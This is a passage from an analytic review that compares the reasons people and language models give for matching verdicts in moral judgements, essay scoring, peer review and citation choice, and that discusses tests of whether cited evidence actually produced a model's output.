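The company studies compared models only with one another. Research on moral judgement and student work also collects verdicts and reasons from people. Two people who reach the same verdict may have different reasons too, and comparing them gives a baseline for judging whether the reasons of a person and a model differ more than those of two people.

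### Five hundred moral scenarios

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven language models judge 500 short scenarios and give reasons. The scenarios came from ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, and their majority label was the reference.

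The scenarios cover five domains, with 100 in each, and every question has two possible labels. In commonsense morality, annotators decide whether an action is morally wrong. In deontology, the part of ethics concerned with duties, one character makes a request, another offers an excuse, and annotators decide whether the excuse is reasonable. In justice, they decide whether a claim about what someone deserves is reasonable. In the fourth domain, they decide which of two situations is better, and in the fifth, whether someone's behaviour shows a particular trait.

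In the first three domains, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. Anyone who judged an action wrong ticked at least one of ten principles: avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. The first eight come from the philosopher W. D. Ross and the last two from Audi, who discusses Ross's list in *Kantian Intuitionism as a Framework for the Justification of Moral Judgments* (2015). Each principle names a prima facie obligation, which holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Annotators could tick several principles because a single act can break more than one.

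For deontology, annotators first picked one of four descriptions: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. If they treated the case as a moral matter, they could then tick principles from the same list of ten. For justice, they picked a single reason, such as "deserved" or "not deserved".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority label on 88.9% of scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. These three frontier models agreed with one another on 91.2% of scenarios, while pairs of people agreed on 88.1%. The four open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from its Slovene-centred offshoot GaMS, matched the majority on 78.5% to 85.9%.

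The frontier models' kappas with the majority, 0.849 to 0.857, are higher than the 0.755 between people, but the two calculations seem to allow for chance differently. The models' kappas imply a chance agreement of about 22%, and the people's kappa implies about 51%. On a question with two answers, chance agreement cannot fall below 50% if both sides use the answers in the same proportions. The 22% figure probably comes from pooling the labels of all five domains, which treats "option A" as a possible answer to a question about theft. If chance agreement were 51% for both, the frontier models' kappas would be 0.76 to 0.77, almost the same as the figure for people.

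High label agreement is also partly a result of how the scenarios were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded the scenarios with low agreement. They did not filter for agreement on reasons, so people as well as models were likely to agree more on labels than on reasons.

| Reasons chosen | Between people | Between people and models | Between frontier models | Between open models |
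|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in commonsense morality (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Principles in deontology (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 | 0.297 |
| Description of the excuse (exact match) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Justice reason (exact match) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.573 |

People's principles overlapped less with the models' principles than with other people's, but only by 0.07 in commonsense morality and 0.03 in deontology. Machidon and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with at most 100 scenarios per domain, a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The figures for overlap between people and models also combine all seven models, so the weaker ones may be lowering them. The frontier models' overlap with one another differs much more from the overlap among people than the overlap between people and models does.

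People and the frontier models differed consistently in the principles they chose. Harm was the most common choice for everyone in commonsense morality, at 41% for people and 35% for the frontier models. The frontier models chose respectfulness more often than people did (26% against 18%), while people more often chose truthfulness and keeping promises. In deontology, people chose keeping promises most often (27%), and the models chose it far less.

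### The stolen car at the toll booth

In one deontology scenario, someone asks a driver whether they're supposed to pay cash at the toll booth. The driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong".

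The same shift appears across the deontology scenarios. People most often chose the description "irrelevant" (38% of their choices), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time and the open models 56%. Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how morally charged a situation is without accounting for how the excuse relates to the duty.

That is plausible for the toll booth, but the form allowed only one description per excuse. A model's reasons could include both that the theft is irrelevant to the toll and that theft is wrong, and one of these would have to be left out. Beesetty's single labels for mathematics errors had the same problem.

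Another scenario fits the researchers' explanation less well. Someone is asked whether they're supposed to walk the dog soon and answers that they walked him yesterday. All three people called this excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong, even though the scenario has little moral charge. Some models may have paired "morally wrong" with "unreasonable" and chosen it whenever they rejected an excuse.

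Changing the excuse would help separate these explanations. If the driver said "No because this car is blue", a model that uses "morally wrong" for every bad excuse would use that label again, while a model that was reacting to the theft should switch to "irrelevant". An admirable but irrelevant excuse, such as having given blood that morning, would show whether the difference in reasons can change the verdict. A model that checks relevance would reject the excuse, but one that judges its moral quality might accept it.

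### Claude and Gemini

Claude and Gemini matched the majority label almost equally often, but Gemini's reasons departed substantially further from people's. Machidon and colleagues measure this departure by comparing how often a model and the human annotators used each category:

deviation = (1/R) Σ |m(r) − h(r)|

R is the number of categories, m(r) is the share of the model's choices in category r, and h(r) is the share of people's choices in that category. If people choose "irrelevant" 40% of the time and a model does so 10% of the time, that category adds 0.30 to the sum.

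The overall label agreement figures include two domains that have no fixed reasons to compare. On the three that do, Gemini's average label agreement is 0.903 and Claude's is 0.890. Gemini therefore matched people's verdicts slightly more often where the researchers compared reasons, which makes it more striking that its reasons were further from people's. Leaving out the other two domains also weakens the apparent contrast between Gemma 12B's poor label agreement and its fairly human-like reasons. On the three domains with fixed reasons, its label agreement was as good as that of the larger Gemma 27B. Its labels were poor mainly in the domain that compares two situations, where it matched the majority only half the time.

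However, the deviation compares only totals, so Claude's low deviation shows that it used the categories about as often as people did, but not that it used them for the same scenarios.

Fields with few categories can also dominate an average of deviations. The largest possible deviation is 2/R, where R is the number of categories, so it is 0.5 for the four descriptions of an excuse and 0.2 for the ten principles. The gap between Claude and Gemini could come mostly from the excuse descriptions. Claude also matched people's labels more often than Gemini in deontology (0.939 against 0.888), which may explain some of its advantage there.

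### Whether the verdicts matched

Showing that models agree with people for different reasons requires comparing their reasons only in scenarios where they reached the same verdict. Machidon and colleagues never state that they restricted the overlap figures in this way. Models and people did agree on the toll-booth scenario, but the averages may include scenarios on which they disagreed.

In commonsense morality, the instructions may partly explain the overlap figures. Only someone who judged an action wrong ticked any principles, so if the researchers skipped pairs with a missing list, every remaining pair agreed that the action was wrong. If they counted a missing list as an empty one, each disagreement over the label added an overlap of zero. For example, if a person and a model both called 45 actions wrong and disagreed about ten others, an overlap of 0.43 on the 45 would appear as 0.35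 on all 55, the figure in the table. The overlap between people would also rise if their disagreements were left out, so the order of the figures would probably stay the same.

The deontology overlap is harder to interpret. A person who marks an excuse "irrelevant" may never reach the list of principles, while a model that marks it "morally wrong" does. The 0.235 either reflects the difference in descriptions a second time, if the researchers scored missing lists as no overlap, or covers only the scenarios that both sides saw as moral matters, if they excluded missing lists.

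On questions of justice, the reason for a verdict is nearly the same as the verdict, because whether someone finds a claim of desert reasonable tends to determine whether they choose "deserved" or "not deserved". One of the study's main examples is a seller who claims to deserve good publicity from a customer after selling him a nice truck. People accepted the claim, and the frontier models rejected it. Since they disagreed about the verdict, the example cannot illustrate the same verdict for different reasons.

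*HEART* (2026) had people and LLM judges choose the better of two replies to someone seeking emotional support, and compared their reasons only when they chose the same reply. In 68% of these cases, both sides mentioned a given theme or both left it out. This figure counts shared omissions as matches, so if each side mentioned a random fifth of the themes, they would also match 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²).

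Machidon and colleagues could answer the question with their existing data. They would need to recalculate each figure using only the cases where a person and a model gave the same label, and do the same for pairs of people.

### What a list of ten principles can record

A fixed list makes reasons easy to match, but it also produces matches by chance. If two people each named one principle at random, in proportion to the human shares for commonsense morality, they would both name harm or both name respectfulness about 20% of the time. A person and a frontier model would do so 19% of the time. Chance therefore inflates the overlap between people and the overlap between people and models by a similar amount, so it probably does not explain the gap between them. The gap could arise if people and models ticked different numbers of principles, because lists of unequal length lower the Jaccard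 overlap.

The categories can also create differences in the reasons annotators give. Someone who reads a friend's private messages breaks trust, shows disrespect and may cause harm, so two annotators could object to the same thing and tick different boxes. The order of the boxes may matter as well. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of moral wrongs in both orders, because earlier research found that the order and labelling of options shift models' answers. Order and wording affect people's moral judgements too. Machidon and colleagues used a single prompting procedure, so shuffling the list would be a useful check.

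A short list can also hide the range of people's reasons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected free-text reasons from people and models for judgements on 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum, and sorted them into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. But the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's, so a form limited to ten values would have missed most of people's mentions. Part of the difference may come from comparing thousands of commenters with repeated answers from ten models.

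How the researcher asks for reasons affects the result even without a fixed list. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Three frontier models scored 68 to 72% against these lists in open-ended answers on 100 dilemmas. When asked to write such lists themselves, as the philosophers had, the models captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points.

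An open-ended answer can therefore leave out points that a model is able to identify. But a long list will also cover more points by chance. Coverage rose from 54% to 81% for LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, which suggests that general points account for much of the coverage. Comparing each model's list with the philosophers' points for a different dilemma would show how much coverage general points can produce.

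### Rationales for student writing

An earlier study, *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025), directly compared rationales for the same score. It used 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, scored each email from 0 to 6 and explained the score. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

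Two human raters scored the emails, but rationales were available from only one. When a model gave the same score as that rater, the average embedding similarity between their rationales ranged from 0.43 for GPT-4 to 0.60 for o1. Hua and colleagues conclude that similarity was consistently higher when scores matched, but their figures show nearly the opposite for small score differences.

| Model | Similarity when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one point |
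|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |

For six of the seven models, rationales were more similar to the human rater's when the scores differed by a point than when they matched. Most figures in the last column are based on 10 to 14 emails, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the conclusion that matching scores went with more similar reasons. Similarity was lower for the few two-point differences. The models that scored most like the human rater also didn't give the most similar rationales. GPT-4o had the highest weighted kappa (0.86) but a similarity of only 0.45, while o1 had a kappa of 0.66 and the highest similarity. Across all seven models, the correlation between kappa and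 similarity is about 0.07.

Before comparing the rationales, the researchers removed all non-English characters, including any Chinese phrases a rater had quoted from an email. They also removed common words using a standard list that includes "not", so "does not address the question" looks much like "addresses the question". The similarity figures therefore measure shared vocabulary about writing quality much better than they measure shared evidence. Without a second person's rationales for comparison, it is also impossible to tell whether a similarity of 0.45 is low.

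Newer research on marking covers far more students but usually relies on the marks or feedback to infer which evidence the raters used. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* compares Qwen with human raters on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. Their overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen's depended more on grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure, while the human raters tolerated minor errors and gave more weight to content and presentation.

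Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, compared human marks with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They also measured 33 linguistic features of the assignments, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity. Similarly, the models' marks were more strongly related to these features than the human marks were. However, the best weighted kappas ranged from 0.35 to 0.62 across the universities, so this is not a clear case of the same mark for different reasons. The human marks may also contain more random variation than the models' marks, which would weaken their relationship with any feature.

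*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compares instructors' and models' comments on 3,041 answers to computer science questions. The grades from three inexpensive models correlated with instructors' grades at 0.79 to 0.82. Instructors pointed out a misconception in 15% of their comments and the models in 5 to 7%. For the weakest answers, the instructors' figure rose to 32%, while the models' stayed between 5 and 7%. The models' comments were less than half as long, which left less room to discuss misconceptions, yet 75 to 92% of them included a suggestion, compared with 16% of instructors' comments. The models received an ideal answer to compare with the student's, which may have led them to list what was missing. The researchers identified misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they would have missed comments that explained an error in other words.

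### Evidence from group discussions

*CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. Its system uses GPT-4.1 to assess how well students work together in group discussions. It scores seven qualities, including communication and the handling of conflict, from 0 to 100, and gives a short analysis and transcript excerpts for each score. Two or three education researchers did the same for each of ten discussions, without seeing the model's output.

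The model's scores fell within the range of the experts'. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.637 among the experts and 0.639 with the model added. To compare the reasons, Xie and colleagues gave pairs of assessments to Claude Sonnet 4, which rated from 1 to 5 how much the two assessments drew on similar moments in the discussion. Expert pairs averaged 2.82 and expert-model pairs averaged 2.65, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.277).

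This is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. The p-value implies a rough 95% interval for the model's disadvantage from slightly below zero to about half a point. Half a point would be a substantial gap, since the average for pairs of experts varied only from 2.40 to 3.27 across the seven qualities. The interval should probably be wider, because many pairs come from the same ten discussions. The largest gap in evidence was for communication, where expert pairs averaged 2.87 and expert-model pairs 2.23. That gap was not significant, but a second rating, of whether both assessments described the same behaviour, showed a gap of the same size that was significant.

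The evidence rating depends on more than evidence, because Claude saw the written analyses as well as the excerpts. If one assessor had left the evidence field blank, Claude treated this as agreement when the conclusions were similar. Embedding similarity was higher for expert-model pairs (0.48) than for expert pairs (0.44), the reverse of Claude's ratings. The comparison also included pairs with different scores, so it does not isolate cases where assessors gave the same score for different reasons.

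| Study | Material | How it compares reasons | Restricted to matching verdicts | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machidon and colleagues | 300 scenarios with fixed reasons | Categories chosen from a list | Not stated | Yes |
| Hua and colleagues | 30 emails | Embedding similarity | Yes, with unequal scores reported separately | No |
| Xie and colleagues | 10 discussions | Ratings by another model | No | Yes |

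The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is the strongest of these results because it is large and appears in both groups of models. The toll-booth case shows that it can occur even when everyone gives the same verdict. Its weakness is in what the options mean, and more scenarios of the same kind would not fix that. In Xie and colleagues' study, experts and the model could choose any moment in the discussion, which is closer to how people normally cite evidence, but ten discussions are too few to show that the model's choices matched an expert's as closely as another expert's would. Narrowing the interval to a tenth of a point either way would take roughly 90 discussions. The assessments contain excerpts from the transcripts, so the researchers could also count shared passages directly, without asking another model to judge similarity.

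## Whether models share reasons more than people do

Citing different evidence for the same score counts against two models only if people who agree usually cite the same evidence, and often they do not. In *But the reviewers are making different criticisms of my paper!*, Fiske and Fogg (1990) reported that two reviewers of the same manuscript usually had no critical point in common. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) starts from that result and measures how much today's reviewers repeat one another.

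Some of this lack of overlap arises because a reviewer can raise any of dozens of points. Language inference is a more controlled task. Annotators read two sentences and label the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither.

### People who choose the same label

For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 English speakers label 122 pairs of sentences and explain their labels, with at least ten explanations per pair. In the first sentence of one pair, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead. The second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. One pointed out that the speaker had named winter, not summer, and the other reasoned that someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer.

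Jiang and colleagues found cases like this in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%. The rate may be lower in ordinary text. Earlier annotators had disagreed about the labels of 110 of these pairs, and sentences that allow several labels may also allow more reasons for each label.

Most items in *LITEX* also had explanations from more than one category, but this is a looser test than the one Jiang and colleagues used. They looked for very different explanations, while *LITEX* counts any change of category, and its categories sometimes separate reasons that are nearly the same. In one item, the question is whether a person working outside "with a pile of coconuts on the ground" is near a pile of coconuts. One annotator wrote that "with" implies "near", and another wrote that a person who is with the coconuts is near them. *LITEX* puts one explanation under word meaning and the other under knowledge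 of the world.

Highlighted words are no more reliable as a guide to reasons. In the sweatshirt and tank top example, the highlights were the same but the reasons differed. *LITEX* also includes an item whose annotators highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the *LITEX* categories to the explanations that Jiang and colleagues had collected and to a second dataset of 500 sentence pairs. They followed four annotators in each dataset.

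| How the four annotators labeled the pair | Same category of reason, Jiang and colleagues' data | Same category of reason, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 62% | 76% |
| Three against one | 56% | 60% |
| Two against two | 60% | 56% |
| All three labels used | 54% | 50% |

In Jiang and colleagues' data, people who agreed on the label were hardly more likely to give the same kind of reason than people who split evenly on it. The link between agreeing on the label and giving the same kind of reason was stronger in the second dataset. None of these percentages are corrected for chance matches, which must be common because a few categories cover most of the explanations.

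Explanations in the same category can also contain different reasons. Two annotators rejected the claim that an author's hunches about agency management were unrealistic. One argued that people who write about a subject usually know it, and the other argued that the author had offered evidence. Both explanations fall in the category of inferential knowledge. Even with categories this broad, people who chose the same label gave different kinds of reasons in a quarter to more than a third of comparisons.

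### Reviews of 82 scientific papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the criticisms of human and AI reviewers. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose official reviews and pre-review manuscripts were both public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed these manuscripts. The models could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publisher's sites so that the models could not find the published reviews. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

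Kim and colleagues compare criticisms by dividing each one into three levels. The target is the part of the paper the criticism is about, such as a figure, an equation or a claim. The criticism itself is what the reviewer thinks is wrong with the target. The evidence is the support the reviewer gives, such as a quotation from the paper, a piece of code or an outside reference. Two reviewers who both discuss Figure 2 share a target, but if one complains about missing error bars and the other about the colors, their criticisms differ. If both complain about missing error bars but quote different sentences from the methods section, they share the criticism but not the evidence.

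There were about 65,000 pairs of criticisms to compare, so GPT-5.4 did the matching. On 164 pairs that the researchers had labeled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time about whether two criticisms were the same and 83.5% of the time about the exact level at which they matched. Kim and colleagues corrected the results for GPT-5.4's error rates, using the same formula as Lee and colleagues.

| What two criticisms of the same paper share | Two human reviewers | A human and an AI reviewer | Two AI reviewers |
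|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the targets differ | 88.3% | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| Target only | 8.4% | 14.8% | 20.2% |
| Target and criticism | 3.1% | 4.9% | 17.9% |
| Target, criticism and evidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% |

If we add the last two rows, criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. AI reviewers still matched more often when both reviewers criticized the same part of the paper. In those cases, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about half the time, compared with 29% for two humans.

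Yet only about 15% of the AI reviewers' matching criticisms also had the same evidence. The figure for human reviewers was about 9%, but the comparison is weak because the models had to attach quotations to every criticism and the human reviewers did not.

The study also measures coverage, the share of one human reviewer's points that other reviewers also raised.

| Compared with one human reviewer's criticisms | Same target | Same criticism |
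|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

The AI reviewers found most of the places that a human reviewer objected to, but often objected to something else there. They also repeated one another. If three reviewers each covered 27.1% of the criticisms independently, together they would cover about 61%, well above the 46.3% that the AI reviewers covered. Three human reviewers would probably also overlap more than independent reviewers would, since some flaws are easy for anyone to spot.

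About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer raised. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that a human had also raised.

### How large the gap is

The figures of 21% and 3% exaggerate the gap, because the human reviews were longer. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, and the average was 4.2. Human reviews averaged 8.8, and one had 72. The share of matching pairs falls as lists get longer, even if the lists are identical. With two identical lists of four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%, but with lists of nine, 9 of 81 match, or 11%.

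It is fairer to ask how many of one reviewer's criticisms another reviewer also makes. For two humans, the answer is 25.8%. For two AI reviewers, the pair rate allows a rough estimate. If each criticism has a 20.9% chance of matching each of the other reviewer's 4.2, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.209)^4.2 ≈ 63%

The same calculation gives 26% for two humans, almost exactly the reported figure. For human criticisms matched by one AI reviewer, it gives 20%, compared with the reported 27%. The estimate is therefore approximate, but it suggests that AI reviewers share criticisms two or three times as often as human reviewers do, rather than six times.

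The limit of five may also have made the AI reviewers more alike by forcing each model to choose its main objections, while the human reviewers could add minor ones. Major flaws may be easier to agree on. The scientists rated the significance of every correct criticism, so the researchers could check this by comparing only criticisms rated significant.

The human rate is also uncertain because it is close to the matcher's error rate. In the hand-labeled sample, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of different criticisms, which gives a corrected rate of 3.4% for human pairs. That rate would be 5.7% if it had wrongly matched one pair and 0.8% if it had wrongly matched five. The rate for AI pairs would stay between 19% and 23%. The AI reviewers are more alike than the human reviewers in every case, but the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate varies from 4 to more than 20. The sample also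 contained no pairs of human criticisms, so the researchers had to assume that the matcher has the same error rate on those.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers were chosen and instructed. Journal editors often look for reviewers with different expertise, whereas the three models received the same instructions and list of criteria. The comparison also includes reviewers regardless of their overall verdict, so it doesn't measure how much reviewers share criticisms when they reach the same verdict.

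### Conference reviewers who repeat one another

Many human reviewers now use language models, which makes recent human reviews a less independent baseline. Gusev studied reviews submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-6 Luna listed the problems each review raised, then grouped those that several reviews of the same paper shared. Gusev measured agreement with the overlap coefficient, which is the number of problems two lists share divided by the length of the shorter list.

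| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| New problems added by a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Reviews flagged by an AI-text detector | 44.6% | 62.7% |

The number of shared problems nearly doubled while the reviews stayed about the same length, so shorter lists do not explain the rise. These levels cannot be compared with Kim and colleagues' 25.8%, because Gusev's matcher grouped two problems only if a single fix would resolve both. No person checked the grouping, but four different models each ran the whole procedure on a smaller sample, and the increases ranged from 7.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

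In 2027, pairs of reviews flagged by the detector overlapped by 27.5%, and pairs of unflagged reviews overlapped by 14.5%. Some of that difference arises because some papers have more obvious problems than others. When Gusev compared flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper across both years, the gap was 4.5 points, or 7.7 points with a method that could use more of the papers.

Similar wording could make reviews easier to match even if their content were no more alike. To test this, Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews while keeping their points. Overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so wording explains only a small part of the gap.

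Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take ideas from a model and write them up in their own words, which a text detector would miss. The conference also changed its form for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have led reviewers to concentrate on the same main problems. The new form would not explain why flagged reviews overlap more than unflagged reviews of the same paper.

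Reviews of the same paper shared nearly twice as many problems in 2027 as in 2026, but their embeddings were about equally similar in both years. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between reviews of different papers in the same area and 1 means identical embeddings, they scored 0.65 in 2026 and 0.66 in 2027.

### Which papers models choose to cite

Choosing papers to cite is similar to choosing passages that support a score. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which is training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each of 120 prompts showed a random 30 of these papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, reassigned the years and hid the journals and citation counts.

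The researchers measured how often each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cited each paper when it was available, compared with chance. These preferences had an average correlation of 0.65 between models, or 0.71 after a correction for random variation. The corrected correlations were 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies, so using models from several companies would add only a little variety.

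The models tended to favor papers about core methods over papers about applications. Paraphrasing the abstracts barely changed GPT-5 mini's preferences, so the model was responding to the papers' topics rather than their wording.

Eight experts completed 53 of the same prompts. The leading models' citations overlapped with the experts' about as much as expected by chance, at roughly three papers per prompt. The models' citations overlapped with one another about twice as much as expected by chance. The experts' pooled choices showed no stable preference for particular papers.

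The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the models share a preference than that experts in general do not. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison is mostly between eleven models and one person. Leaving that expert out did not change the overall result, but only 12 prompts remained.

The shared preference also appeared only when the models had to leave papers out. In trial runs with no limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked random. A limit on citations can therefore reveal a shared preference that longer lists hide. It can also hide agreement, as in the earlier example of two models that agree on 12 relevant passages but are allowed to cite only five. A study of cited evidence should ideally collect both a short list and a complete one.

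### When people and models have the same task

Identical instructions may have made the models more alike in both the review study and the highlighting study. The citation experiment gave experts and models the same papers and the same limit, but it had too few experts to measure how much the experts agreed with one another.

The moral-judgement study comes closest to a fair comparison because people and models had the same scenarios and the same list of principles. The frontier models' choices still overlapped more than people's, so a shared task does not seem to account for the whole gap. The result may not hold for weaker models, since pairs of small models in the highlighting study agreed no more than pairs of readers did.

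Models can give different reasons and still have more reasons in common than people do. By the rough estimate from Kim and colleagues' data, more than a third of one AI reviewer's criticisms had no match in another's, compared with about three quarters for human reviewers. Low overlap between two models is therefore not enough to show that they reason unusually differently, and high overlap may come partly from a habit that models share.

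Kokubu's company scores have no human baseline of this kind. If several analysts scored the same ten firms using the same passages and instructions, the overlap in their citations would show whether the models' average of 0.61 is high or low. The analysts would need to work separately and without a language model, because Gusev's results suggest that model-assisted citations could make people look more alike than they are.

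## Whether the cited evidence produced the score

A model can cite a passage that had no effect on its score and leave out one that did. In the opening example, model A cites passages 3, 8, 14 and 21 of the company report, model B cites 8, 11, 19 and 25, and both give a 4. Both scores might depend on the 2030 target in passage 3, which B does not cite. The models would then have used the same evidence while citing mostly different passages. Or A's score might depend on the emissions table in passage 14 and B's on the chief executive's pledge in passage 11. Deleting passage 8, which both models cite, would then change neither score.

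Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how well a rationale agrees with people's judgement of the evidence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for citations. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, but faithful only if the model used the source to produce the claim. Model B's citation of the plan to close a coal plant could be correct and persuasive to any analyst without having affected the model's score.

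A rationale can help predict a model's answers without being specific to that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge tried to predict models' answers with and without their written reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that had not written the reasoning, presumably because most of it was about the task rather than Llama.

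### Removing the evidence, or keeping nothing else

DeYoung and colleagues propose two tests that change the text and run the model again. They designed them for models that choose between labels:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model gives its original answer j after reading the whole text x. The cited evidence is r, and x∖r is the text without it. If the evidence matters, removing it should make the model much less confident in j, so comprehensiveness should be high. If the evidence is enough alone, keeping only r should barely change the model's confidence, so sufficiency should be close to zero. Some later work, including *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), reverses sufficiency so that higher is better.

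For a numerical score, the analyst can replace the probability with the average score over several runs. The probability of a 4 would work poorly because it also falls when the score rises to 5. Suppose model A averages 4.0 on the full report, 2.8 without its four cited passages and 3.7 on those four passages alone. Comprehensiveness is then 1.2 points and sufficiency is 0.3. The cited passages had a large effect and were nearly enough to produce the score, but the rest of the report added a little.

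| Score without the cited passages | Score on the cited passages alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The model needed the cited evidence, and it was enough |
| Falls | Falls | The cited evidence mattered, but so did uncited evidence |
| Holds | Holds | The cited evidence was enough, but so was something else in the text |
| Holds | Falls | The citations had little to do with the score |

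The analyst should compare these results with random deletions, since a model might mark down any report with four passages missing. If removing four uncited passages of similar length lowers A's score by 0.2, the cited passages account for about 1.0 point of the 1.2-point drop. A model that gives almost anything a 4 will also give its cited passages alone a 4, so the analyst should also check what score it gives four random passages alone.

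Without a fixed standard for influence, almost any source can seem influential. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives an example in which a small model answered a question from retrieved documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. But the cutoff for "influential" is normally the median effect for that question, so about half of the documents will pass it however small their effects are. The measure also counts changes in an answer's wording.

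DeYoung and colleagues' results show why agreement with people is a poor substitute for these tests. One of their models classified film reviews almost perfectly. The words with the highest attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different words, were a fairly good match for the words people had marked (0.417, where 1 is perfect). Words chosen by LIME, a method that tries many altered versions of a text, were a worse match (0.280). Yet removing LIME's words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the attention words and 0.058 for random ones. The test favors LIME, which selects words in much the same way that the test checks them.

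Random variation between runs is a bigger problem for LLM judges than for these older models. If a single score has a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.32, so only drops of more than about 0.6 points would be distinguishable from random variation. Detecting a drop of 0.3 would take about 20 runs of each version.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, deleted one article at a time from the prompts given to a model that forecasts news events. They did this for 354 questions and compared forecasts averaged over three runs. Of 1,303 deletions, 460 moved the forecast probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the original prompt.

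The researchers interpret these 107 cases as hidden influence, but some are probably noise. If single forecasts varied from run to run with a standard deviation of only 6.5 points, two averages of three forecasts would differ by more than five points about a third of the time, even if the missing article had no effect. The researchers observed 35%. When a forecast moved by chance, the reasoning would often show no unusual change, so 23% may be too high.

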